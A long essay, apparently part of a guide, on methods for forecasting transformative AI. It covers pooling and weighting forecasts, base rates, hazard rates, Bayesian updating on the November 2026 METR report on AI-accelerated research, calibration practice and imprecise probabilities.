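Epoch AI's review is the fullest published attempt to combine TAI forecasts, but its inputs are from 2022 and now outdated. Eight staff members gave weights to five models and, separately, to five judgment-based forecasts. The models were Bio Anchors, Davidson's base rates, an extrapolation of the rate of major discoveries in AI, an estimate of when computers could emulate a human brain, and a forecast based on how often the world economy had switched to a faster kind of growth. The judgment-based forecasts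 came from AI Impacts' 2022 survey, Metaculus, Ajeya Cotra, Holden Karnofsky, and Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters.

| Model | TAI or AGI by 2050 | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | 47% | 0.50 |
| Davidson's base rates | 11% | 0.28 |
| Switches in economic growth | 8% | 0.16 |
| Rate of AI discoveries | 8% | 0.03 |
| Brain emulation | 25% | 0.03 |

| Judgment-based forecast | TAI or AGI by 2050 | Average weight |
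|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 60% | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | 63% | 0.23 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 60% | 0.17 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 44% | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey | 40% | 0.08 |

Epoch AI combined the models' estimates with a linear pool because each model starts from different assumptions, and the weights represented the chance that those assumptions were right. It combined people's estimates with the geometric mean of odds because those people had already considered many kinds of evidence. The combined probability of transformative AI by 2050 was 27% from the models and 57% from the people.

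The choice of pooling rule explains little of this gap. Pooling the figures in the tables again with each rule gives:

| | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Five models | 29% | 24% |
| Five judgment-based forecasts | 57% | 57% |

The models' combined estimate is 27%, against 57% for the judgment-based forecasts, because three of the models, with almost half the weight, gave about 10% by 2050. No judgment-based forecast was below 40%. Epoch AI suggested that most of the forecasters were probably reasoning from recent progress in AI, which the base-rate models ignore. It called the models "prior-forming" and the judgment-based forecasts "posterior-forming", so the 27% is partly a starting point for the kind of reasoning behind the 57%.

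The weights mattered more than the rule for combining the estimates. The five models give a combined 41% with the weights of the staff member who most favoured Bio Anchors, and 16% with the weights of the one who trusted it least. For the judgment-based forecasts, the result ranges only from 54% to 59% depending on whose weights are used, because the forecasts were so similar.

Epoch AI warned that its results depended even more on the method of combination than on the weights. That isn't true of the 2050 figures, but it may be true of the tails. The linear pool of the models did not reach 90% until the year 3022, because it averages in models that gave only 15% to 21% by 2100. Epoch AI fitted a curve to each forecast's known points to get dates that the sources had not stated, so the 3022 date depends heavily on the shape of those curves. The fitted curves also explain why the published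 pool is 27% instead of 29%. The curve fitted to Karnofsky's forecast gave a 24% chance of TAI by 2030, although he had said only "more than 10%" by 2036. Epoch AI told readers to expect such distortions.

The 27% has two other problems. The weights add up to 1, which leaves no chance that all five models are wrong. The base rates also describe what to believe before looking at the evidence that Bio Anchors uses, so they are not a rival theory to it. The judgment-based forecasts overlap too. Cotra based her forecast on Bio Anchors, her own model, and Karnofsky relied on it heavily, so forecasts influenced by Bio Anchors carry at least 29% of the weight on that side.

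### Snodin's 40 hours

Ben Snodin, who gave the 43% chance cited earlier that AGI would be transformative, spent about 40 hours on a personal forecast in the early 2020s. He arrived at a 5% chance of TAI by 2030, 14% by 2040, 21% by 2050 and 37% by 2100. Those numbers are out of date, but he is one of the few individuals who have published their whole procedure.

Snodin first built an "inside view" from personal reasoning, which capped the chance of TAI at that 43%. Snodin split the 43% between two cases, giving a 30% chance that neural networks would basically be enough and a 70% chance that they would not. Snodin used a more cautious version of Bio Anchors for the first case and guessed the dates for the second.

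The "outside view" was a linear pool of other people's forecasts:

| Source | Weight |
|---|---|
| Davidson's base rates, using only the reference class most like TAI | 30% |
| Davidson's base rates with his own numbers | 20% |
| Bio Anchors with Cotra's own numbers | 20% |
| AI Impacts' 2016 survey | 10% |
| Two people who expected TAI soon | 10% |
| One person who expected it late | 10% |

Snodin then listed possible biases and sorted them by whether they called for earlier or later dates and for a narrower or wider forecast. After informally weighing them against each other, Snodin moved the inside view three years later and multiplied its probabilities by 1.1, and moved the outside view seven years later. In the final forecast, Snodin gave 20% of the weight to the adjusted inside view, 40% to the adjusted outside view and 40% to the unadjusted outside view. Snodin kept half of the outside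 view's weight unadjusted because the adjustments themselves felt like personal judgment.

Snodin's final curve rises by about 0.7 percentage points a year in the 2040s. If the outside view rose at a similar rate, the last step, a seven-year delay with a 40% weight, lowered the forecast by only about two points. The choice of sources had a much larger effect. Half of the outside view came from Davidson's method, so base rates made up 40% of the final forecast.

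One commenter thought Snodin was just including whatever forecasts were around by giving 10% weight to people with short timelines and 10% to people with long ones. The commenter would have preferred Snodin to choose two people who seemed well informed and reasoned differently, and to weight them equally because neither was clearly better. This would still have been a judgment, but readers could have disputed the reason for it.

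Commenters also noticed that Snodin deferred to others on dates but not on whether AGI would be transformative, even though most of the community disagreed with the 43% estimate. Snodin answered that this figure applied only to the inside view, which had a small weight. That is a fair defence, but it doesn't justify the 20% weight. Snodin had already called the balance between the two views "pretty arbitrary" and named it as one of the choices that most affected the result.

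### The running example

The running example gives a weight of 0.1 to the base rate, 0.5 to the model and 0.4 to the survey. The linear pool is

0.1 × 3.4% + 0.5 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 48%.

For the geometric mean, the odds are 0.035, 4 and 0.25:

0.035^0.1 × 4^0.5 × 0.25^0.4 = 0.82, which is a probability of 45%.

Equal weights lower both answers a good deal:

| Weights (base rate, model, survey) | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
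|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 48% | 45% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 34% | 25% |

With the chosen weights, switching the combination rule changes the answer by three points, while moving to equal weights changes it by 14 or 20. Moving a tenth of the total weight from the survey to the model raises the linear pool by six points. The combined figure is therefore not robust to the choice of weights. It is a compromise between one estimate that TAI before 2040 is likely and two that it is unlikely, and no outcome data exist to show how much to trust each of them.

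The two rules also react very differently to doubt about the base rate, which is the least certain of the three inputs. These are the results with the chosen weights:

| Base rate used | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26% (one transformation per 5,000 years) | 48% | 39% |
| 3.4% (the running example) | 48% | 45% |
| 15.5% (Laplace's rule) | 50% | 49% |

Someone who uses the geometric mean with a very low base rate should be confident that it deserves to be that low.

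### Is the base rate a voice or a prior?

If you give the base rate a weight, you treat it as a third forecaster. But in Bayesian reasoning it is a prior, or starting probability. According to *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026), the correct way to combine independent evidence is to add each expert's contribution to the prior's log-odds.

In the running example, if the model and the panel both started from 3.4% and used independent evidence, the combined odds are 4 × 0.25 × 0.966/0.034 = 28, or a probability of 97%. Even the panel's 20% counts in favour of TAI, because moving from 3.4% to 20% takes evidence that multiplies the odds by about seven.

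In fact their evidence overlaps. Applying the shared-information formula directly to log-odds, as a simplification, gives these results:

| Correlation between their evidence | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 59% |
| 1 | 50% |

A lower base rate would raise every figure except the last, because forecasters who reached 20% and 80% from a lower starting probability must have had stronger evidence.

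This assumes that both sources started from the base rate. A sceptic could say that the modellers never considered it and in effect started at 50%. Their 80% would then reflect evidence that multiplies the odds by only four, which would raise a base rate of 3.4% to 12%. Nobody can say exactly what prior a timelines model contains, so a forecaster can't confidently apply the Bayesian rule to its output.

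The base rate works best as a prior when you weigh the evidence yourself. When you combine finished forecasts, they should mostly account for the base rate already, and giving it a large weight would pull the result towards an estimate made without any knowledge of AI. A small weight can still protect against errors in the forecasts. In the linear pool, the base rate's weight of 0.1 can stand for a 10% chance that the model's and the panel's forecasts are both so wrong that the base rate is a better guide. If you drop the base rate and keep the other two weights in the same proportion, the linear pool is 53% and the geometric mean is 54%.

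### A model that forecasters have already used

Some of LEAP's panelists have presumably read timelines models, so the survey may contain part of the model's answer. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the panel's 20% is itself a linear pool with a 15% weight on a model output of 80%. The panel's view without the model would be

(20% − 0.15 × 80%)/0.85 = 9.4%.

In the running example, the model's total weight would then be 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.56. Replacing the survey's 20% with 9.4% would keep that weight at 0.5 and lower the linear pool from 48% to 44%.

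Surveys rarely collect the information this calculation needs, though asking panelists which models they relied on would help. You can ask individual forecasters directly, group those who rely on the same model, and give each group one weight to divide among its members. The ten colleagues whose dates came from at most two sources would then get at most two shares of the weight instead of ten.

### Setting the weights

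Forecasters who answer many similar questions can learn from past results how much weight to give each estimate, as *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) does for groups of AI forecasters. Forecasts of when TAI will arrive have no such record, so the weights have to be based on reasons for trusting each estimate.

Giving each separate line of evidence equal weight is a good starting point. Lichtendahl and colleagues quote an earlier finding that simple averages seem to do as well as or better than more elaborate methods. Unequal weights help only if you can tell which source is more accurate, and a wrong guess makes the combined estimate worse. Anyone who uses unequal weights should therefore be able to give a reason for each change.

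Recency is one of the better reasons to give one estimate more weight than another. On the Metaculus questions, giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the linear pool's Brier score from 0.138 to 0.122, while switching to the geometric mean without changing the weights improved it only to 0.130. In the running example, recency slightly favours the model, whose output dates from August, over the survey, which dates from spring 2026. Both predate METR's November estimate of faster progress at Anthropic, so updating them would be better than adjusting their weights.

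A source also deserves more weight if it forecasts the right event, which here is TAI. The panel forecast AGI and the model forecasts automated coding. Automated coding is more steps away from TAI than AGI is, which is a reason to keep the model's weight well below 1, however good its code is. A good track record can also justify extra weight, but only if it comes from related questions.

Sarma and colleagues warn that researchers who are optimistic about their field may be more likely to take part in surveys. Question wording is a more serious problem, as AI Impacts' surveys showed, so 2,000 answers to the same question should not get much more weight than 200.

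These reasons support giving the base rate less than an equal share of the weight, because it leaves out all evidence about current AI. They give much weaker grounds for choosing how to divide the rest between the survey and the model. Weights of 0.5 for the survey and 0.4 for the model would be defensible and give a linear pool of 42%.

It is best to write down the weights and the reasons for them before calculating the result, because otherwise a person can choose weights that produce the probability they already believe. With these inputs, someone who believes 60% can get that from the linear pool by giving two thirds of the weight to the model and one third to the survey, and someone who believes 20% can get that by using only the survey.

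## Test the number and revise it as evidence arrives

The geometric mean gave the running example a 45% probability of TAI before 2040. It is hard to judge whether 45% over 13 years is high or low. Most people have a better sense of what could happen in a single year, so a good first test is to convert the number to a yearly probability.

### Hazard rates

The hazard rate is the probability that TAI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. If the hazard rate is the same number h every year, the chance of no TAI from 2027 to 2039 is (1 − h)¹³. Setting this equal to 55% gives

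h = 1 − 0.55^(1/13) = 4.5% a year.

Someone who believes the 45% and has no view about timing within the window should assign 4.5% to 2027 alone. If that seems too high and they would assign only 1% a year through 2029, they need 5.5% a year in the 2030s to get back to 45%. If 5.5% also seems too high, then their 45% is too high as well.

Hazard rates can also show that a curve is steadier than it looks. These are the rates for the invented curve near the start, which gave 40% before 2040:

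| Period | Average probability per year | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 2% | 2.0% |
| 2030–2034 | 4% | 4.7% |
| 2035–2039 | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| 2040–2049 | 2% | 4.0% |
| 2050–2099 | 0.5% | 1.9% |

The yearly probability halves between the early 2030s and the 2040s, but the hazard rate, which is the chance of arrival in a given year if it hasn't happened yet, falls only slightly. The curve puts 40% of the probability before 2040, so two points a year after that is a larger share of what remains. After 2050 the hazard rate itself falls, and the person who drew the curve should be able to explain why.

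In 2022 Ajeya Cotra gave a personal forecast of 35% for TAI by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. The forecast is old, but one commenter's objection to it applies to any forecast curve. The probability rises by 3.75 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040 and by only one point a year after that, so the hazard rate (the yearly chance of TAI if it has not yet arrived) falls from 6.3% to 2.2%. If 2040 comes without TAI, the forecast implies a 20% chance of TAI in the next ten years. The commenter expected to give a much higher figure in that situation.

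Cotra answered that developers were raising their spending on training very quickly, which was easy because they had started from a low level. If TAI still hadn't arrived by the 2040s or 2050s, they would be spending tens of billions of dollars and could not keep up that rate of growth. The commenter agreed that growth would slow at some point, but said you have to be quite sure it slows right around 2040 to get such a sharp bend. Averaging over the possible dates would spread the drop across many years.

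The commenter was right about the bend. A gradual decline in the hazard rate is easier to defend, even if nothing slows down, because every year without TAI is some evidence that TAI is hard to build. If there is an even chance that TAI is easy to build, with a hazard rate of 10% a year, or hard, with a rate of 1%, the chance of TAI before 2040 is 43%, close to the running example. The overall hazard rate starts at 5.5%, but after 13 years without TAI, the chance that TAI is easy to build has dropped to 22%, and the hazard rate for 2040 is 3.0%.

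### Today's credence and tomorrow's

A person who updates correctly can't expect to change their mind in a particular direction on average. Suppose a certain result has a 60% chance of appearing by the end of 2027 if TAI arrives before 2040, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. For someone at 45%, the chance of seeing the result and then TAI is 0.45 × 60% = 27%, and the chance of seeing the result without TAI is 0.55 × 20% = 11%. The result therefore has a 38% chance of appearing. If it does, the person should move to 27/38, or 71%. If it doesn't, they should move to 18/62, or 29%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, is

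0.38 × 71% + 0.62 × 29% = 45%.

This is true of any possible evidence, because the probability of TAI is the probability that TAI arrives and the evidence appears, plus the probability that TAI arrives and the evidence doesn't appear. The person can still predict which way their credence will probably move. Here it has a 62% chance of falling, but a fall would be smaller than a rise.

A forecast with a fixed deadline also changes simply because time passes. With a constant hazard rate of 4.5% a year, the probability of TAI before 2040 falls from 45% to 42% if TAI doesn't arrive in 2027, and to 21% if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2034. Someone who still says 45% at that point has raised their hazard rate to more than 11% a year, perhaps without noticing.

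The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used the rule about averages to limit how strongly people can expect to be persuaded later. Suppose someone's credence is 10%, and the chance that it will ever reach 50% is q. When it does, TAI has a 50% chance of arriving in time, so those cases contribute q × 50% to its probability today. The other cases can't contribute less than zero, so q × 50% can't exceed 10%, and q can't exceed 20%. In general, the chance of ever rising from c to r is at most c/r, so nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence will double.

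Suppose a sceptic gives TAI before 2040 a 5% chance, but would go to 50% if AI ran a leading company's research without human help. If the sceptic thinks there is a 30% chance of seeing that by 2030, those cases alone add 15% (30% of 50%) to the probability of TAI before 2040. The sceptic has to move to at least 15% now, or decide that this evidence is less likely to appear, or would persuade them less, than they first thought. The same arithmetic applies to people who are nearly certain. Someone at 95% should see at most a 10% chance of ever dropping to 50%.

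Carlsmith had broken this rule himself, though in estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe rather than a date. He had published a 5% probability of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% probability that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then. Together these implied that if he ever faced such systems, he would expect to put the danger at only about 8%. When he imagined facing them, he thought he would be far more worried than that, and he concluded that 5% had been too low.

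The rule assumes that the person's judgment will be at least as good in the future as it is now. Carlsmith gave the example of someone who is afraid of flying and knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will jump once they are on the plane. They have no reason to raise it beforehand. A forecaster who expects to become overexcited about the next big model can make the same exception, but should then also distrust the higher estimate when it comes.

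### Likelihood ratios

Multiplying the odds, as in the section on base rates, gives the same answer faster. The multiplier is called the likelihood ratio, and in the example above it is 60% divided by 20%, or 3. Tripling odds of 45 to 55 gives 135 to 55, which is a probability of 71%. Evidence that is three times as likely without TAI would lower the 45% probability to 21%.

Even impressive evidence should change a forecast only if it is more likely under one timeline than another. A common mistake is to ask only whether the news fits with early TAI. A new record on a mathematics test fits very well, but it would also be likely if TAI were 50 years away.

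Evidence that is always there can also be easy to miss. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave a little weight to AI company researchers' repeated predictions that AI would soon automate their work. They reasoned that if nobody at the companies had thought full coding automation was possible by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some did must count slightly in its favour.

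It is best to write down the likelihoods before the evidence arrives, because afterwards almost anything can seem to have been predictable. Each entry needs an observable event, a deadline, someone to judge it and two probabilities. To estimate them, the forecaster can imagine 100 futures with TAI before 2040 and 100 without, and ask in how many of each the event would have happened by the deadline. Here is an invented list for someone at 45%:

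| Event by the end of 2027 | Chance with TAI before 2040 | Chance without | Credence if it happens | Credence if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outside evaluator finds that AI has tripled a leading company's overall pace of progress | 40% | 15% | 69% | 37% |
| Revenue growth at the leading AI companies falls below 50% a year | 10% | 30% | 21% | 51% |
| US labour productivity grows by more than 4% in a year | 15% | 5% | 71% | 42% |
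| A model sets a record on a very hard mathematics test | 95% | 90% | 46% | 29% |

The last column is there because people often forget to update when nothing happens. The forecaster should not multiply the ratios from several rows, since a boom in AI research would make some of the other events more likely too.

Two people can revise their forecasts in opposite directions after the same news if they had expected different things. In 2025, one forecaster considered what to conclude if the length of coding tasks that AI could do was doubling every four months instead of every seven. Someone who had given AGI a 50% chance by 2027 should become slightly less confident, because they must have been expecting even faster progress. Someone at 10% or below should probably raise their estimate, and someone at 20–25% could keep theirs.

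### November 2026

The AI Futures Project's November revision is a good example of a large update because the group published much of its reasoning and critics replied within days. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) prompted the revision. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the twofold speed-up in Anthropic's progress, and it tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the speed-up.

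From this report, Lifland and colleagues derived the 1.7-fold AI speed-up to which their August model had given less than a 4% chance. (A simple way to get about the same figure is to raise the twofold speed-up to the power of 0.8.)

A speed-up of 1.7 may sound small, but it would require a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps for a twofold speed-up. If training compute and better algorithms normally contribute equally to the growth of effective compute, and only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to

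√(labour × experiment compute).

Tripling that rate with the same experiments takes nine times the labour. Cotra gets a range of four to nine because the size of the speed-up is uncertain, then raises the estimate to about ten because researchers who move faster also run out of easy ideas faster. This would be as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic staff had informally reported an uplift of 12.

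Lifland and colleagues filtered their model's runs, keeping only those in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. This applies Bayes' rule to a simulation, because the remaining runs give the model's forecast given that speed-up. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those runs was February 2027. When the team also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because the remaining runs had slower growth than those filtered for November alone.

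The filter has a serious weakness, which is that it takes the model to be right even though a surprise that large should lower trust in it. The group therefore compared the result with simpler methods, which extend a recent trend and mostly ignore any further acceleration:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
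| Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Software uplift gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| A simplified model by Tom Davidson, if software progress alone can sustain an acceleration | 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, filtered for a speed-up of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |

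These results contributed to the authors' shared forecast of 2027. They said they had published in a hurry and might have made modelling errors, but thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. They also had no firm view about why the August model had been wrong. Someone who doesn't know what was wrong with a model can't tell whether its replacement has the same fault.

### How good was the evidence?

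The estimate of a twofold speed-up depends on how one reads the benchmarks. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across methods of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold speed-up, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.3. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for this year, so on that reading the result was hardly a surprise.

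Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Most of the tasks involved had clear answers, so the speed-up may not extend to messier work.

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to doubt that AI explained most of the acceleration. METR had ruled out training compute as the main cause, but not the compute that Anthropic uses for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would make progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

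Tadepalli also thought the staff reports implausible, because if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such trade-offs, the median answer was to give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of their team's computing power, to use current AI instead of an older model, GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculated that this implies AI makes researchers about 1.3 times faster, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%. He expected the true figure to be higher, but not by much.

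This is the most damaging criticism, because it is harder to answer carelessly when asked what you would give up than when asked how many times faster you feel. But OpenAI's researchers work at a different company and were comparing new AI with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so their answers can't rule out a large speed-up at Anthropic.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, benchmark scores predict task lengths 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. If the gap stayed at 33 times, ability at real work would trail the benchmark trend by about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months, which would hardly affect a forecast for 2040. Naam also reports that the gap is widening, which matters much more because it means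 that ability at real work is growing more slowly than the benchmark trend.

How much the report should move a forecast for 2040 depends on how reliable it is. Suppose a true speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026 had a 10% chance if TAI arrives before 2040 and a 4% chance if it doesn't. Knowing about it for certain would multiply the odds by 2.5 and move 45% to 67%. But a forecaster knows only that a report estimated it. Assume such a team would report a speed-up of that size half the time when it is real:

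| Chance of such a report when the speed-up isn't real | Credence in TAI before 2040 after the report |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 2% | 59% |
| 10% | 50% |

The possibility of a false alarm makes a large difference because the speed-up was so unlikely beforehand. The likelihoods in this calculation are invented, so the running example stays at 45%, the result of its August and spring inputs. A real forecaster at the end of 2026 would have to estimate their own likelihoods and include the report as evidence.

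The evidence also bears more on some steps towards TAI than on others. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research, but only moderately towards that automation leading to runaway progress.

### Medians since 2018

It is easier to judge a revision next to a forecaster's earlier ones. These are Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI, by which they now mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI:

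| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

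The early entries are rough. Kokotajlo's 2070 comes from a 30% probability of human-level AI by 2040, and his November 2020 date was for a "point of no return", not AGI. The April 2026 dates assume that both medians moved exactly 18 months, but Kokotajlo and colleagues said "about 1.5 years". In November 2026, the authors' range of 35–65% before 2028 put their medians near the start of 2028.

A median date should move later as years pass without transformative AI. With a constant hazard rate of 4.5% a year, the median is always about 15 years away, so it moves one year later each year. Kokotajlo named 2027 from the end of 2022 until early 2025, so his expected wait shrank from more than four years to about two.

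From 2021 to April 2025, Lifland moved his date earlier five times in a row, by a total of 29 years. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going the same way would have been one in 16. This suggests that he was updating too little each time, and his own reasons support this. In 2021 he discounted early dates because he thought people interested in AI safety were prone to them, and in 2022 he moved his date ten years earlier after badly underestimating progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. Discounting for other people's bias is reasonable, but it can also delay a response to evidence unrelated to those people.

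Both men then moved their forecasts later during 2025. In July, Lifland attributed his change to corrections to the AI 2027 model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. In 2026 both moved their forecasts earlier again. Each change had a stated cause, so the reversal need not suggest indecision. A forecaster who could never reverse would have to ignore any evidence that pointed the other way.

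### Sound updating and overreaction

A run of changes in the same direction suggests updating too little, and frequent reversals suggest updating too much. Correct updating also limits how much a credence should move in total, on average. Successive changes are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up to the variance of the final credence. The final credence will be 0% or 100%, so if today's credence is p, that variance is p(1 − p). For p = 45% this is 0.2475, which allows about 25 changes of ten percentage points, or 99 changes of five points, before the question is settled. One person can exceed the limit by chance, but someone who moves ten points every month can expect to pass it in about two years, so they are probably reacting to noise.

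A single large move, like the one in November, can be sound by these standards if the evidence was both unexpected and reliable. Mowshowitz found it strange that so many people were surprised. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research, and six weeks earlier Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argued that many of the updates corrected an earlier failure to update. He put the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that others had gone too far in treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome.

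Mowshowitz has a point, but a company that wants to impress investors might report fast progress even if it wasn't real. Confirmation by an outside team with access to internal data is therefore new evidence. People who already trusted the companies' statements should have revised their probabilities least in November, because METR's finding was close to what they expected.

Tadepalli called people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". One way to check for this is to look at how someone responds to news that points the other way. In the weeks after METR's report, Google's new models largely caught up with Anthropic's and OpenAI's public models. Tadepalli took this as evidence that AI help with research is not yet decisive, because Google seemed to have had weaker internal models to work with. A forecaster who changed their estimate by several years after METR's report, but not at all after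 Google caught up, should be able to explain why Google's progress was uninformative.

### Measuring reality against a scenario

Kokotajlo and Lifland also revise their dates with a method that needs no probabilities. A forecaster writes a detailed scenario with dates and later measures how fast events are moving compared with it. If events are moving at a fraction f of the scenario's pace, an event the scenario places t years after its start should happen t/f years after that start.

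In *AI 2027*, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, 1.7 to 2.7 years after the scenario was published. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was at 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the transition would come 2.6 to 4.2 years after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70–90%.

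The 65% figure combines very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. One critic pointed out that, by the graders' own estimate, AI sped up software research by only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The critic added that benchmark scores and data-centre construction accounted for much of the 65%.

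Of the measures, that speed-up matters most for the scenario's later events, and it also changed the most. In November, Lifland and colleagues judged that METR's estimate put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. If they are right, the average had hidden that lead. A forecaster who uses this method should therefore decide in advance which measures the later milestones depend on, and report those separately.

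Comparing reality with a scenario forces a forecaster to make many checkable predictions, but it assumes that events will follow the scenario's path at a different speed. It can't show that the path is wrong at a point nobody has reached yet, such as the step from automated research to a transformed economy.

### Practising on questions that resolve within a year

Forecasters can't practise on TAI itself, but they can practise on the many AI questions that resolve soon. A forecaster could write down 50 of these each January, with the current value, the deadline and the source that will settle each one. Recent forecasters have made different mistakes about AI's abilities and its economic effects, so the list should include questions about both. For yes-or-no questions the forecaster states a probability, and for quantities a median and an 80% interval. They revisit the list every month, record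 any changes, and score all the forecasts at the end of the year.

Fifty questions are too few for a detailed calibration check. If ten of them get a 70% forecast, between four and nine will come true about 96% of the time, even for a perfectly calibrated person. The questions also share causes, so it helps to choose questions that depend on different companies and different kinds of evidence.

Even a small sample can show a consistent bias. If someone's medians for 20 quantities are unbiased and the outcomes are independent, the chance that 15 or more outcomes will be above their medians is only 2%. A forecaster who gets this result has probably been expecting too little progress. The monthly changes also show whether the forecaster tends to move in small steps in one direction or to move and then move back.

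Training helps to a limited extent. In 1980 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people detailed feedback on hundreds of their probability judgments. Their calibration improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round. The improvement carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to others. In the US government tournament that identified the superforecasters, less than an hour of training in probability improved Brier scores by about 6–11%. The tournament's questions were mostly about geopolitics and resolved within about a year, so the result supports training for short-range forecasts much more than for a date 13 years away.

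Practice can teach a forecaster how to use probabilities, including what 70% feels like and how far a piece of news should usually move an estimate, but it can't teach them whether automated research leads to a transformed economy. The AI researchers who looked well calibrated in 2016 gave dates that were years too late on similar questions in 2022.

Some questions on the list should therefore be about early steps towards TAI. One good question is whether a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive by the end of 2027, because informed people disagree and the answer will come soon. If one person says 60% and another says 40%, the outcome will favour one of them by a factor of only 1.5. They can each learn more by also writing down now what probability they will give to TAI before 2040 if the answer is yes, and if it is no.

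## Report the number with the precision it can bear

In the running example, the geometric mean came to 45% with the chosen weights and 25% with equal weights. A forecaster who knows this could still publish 45%, publish "between 25% and 50%", or decline to give a number, and each choice has serious defenders.

### One number or a range

Some philosophers think that thin evidence supports only a range of probabilities. Elga (2010) disagrees in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, but gives a good example of their view. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. You have no statistics on whether the next object will be toothpaste, and 54% seems no better supported than 18%. Defenders of ranges would say that your credence should cover an interval such as 10% to 80%, however clever you are.

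The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares an imprecise credence to a committee whose members each hold a different precise probability. In the earlier urn example, someone at exactly 45% prefers the TAI ticket to a draw if 44 of the 100 balls are red, and prefers the draw if 46 are. Someone with a range of 25% to 50% has no preference between the ticket and the draw when the number of red balls is between 25 and 50. Adding one more red ball doesn't give them a preference, as it would if they were indifferent. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, argues against the view that we must always have a precise best guess.

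In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton imagines a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. Most people would find that silly, and Clifton concludes that the only real question is how imprecise our beliefs should be. But the number may seem silly only because its last six digits are useless, since someone can have a precise credence and still see no point in reciting it.

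Elga's case for precise credences uses two bets, which I adapt here to TAI:

| | TAI before 2040 | No TAI before 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

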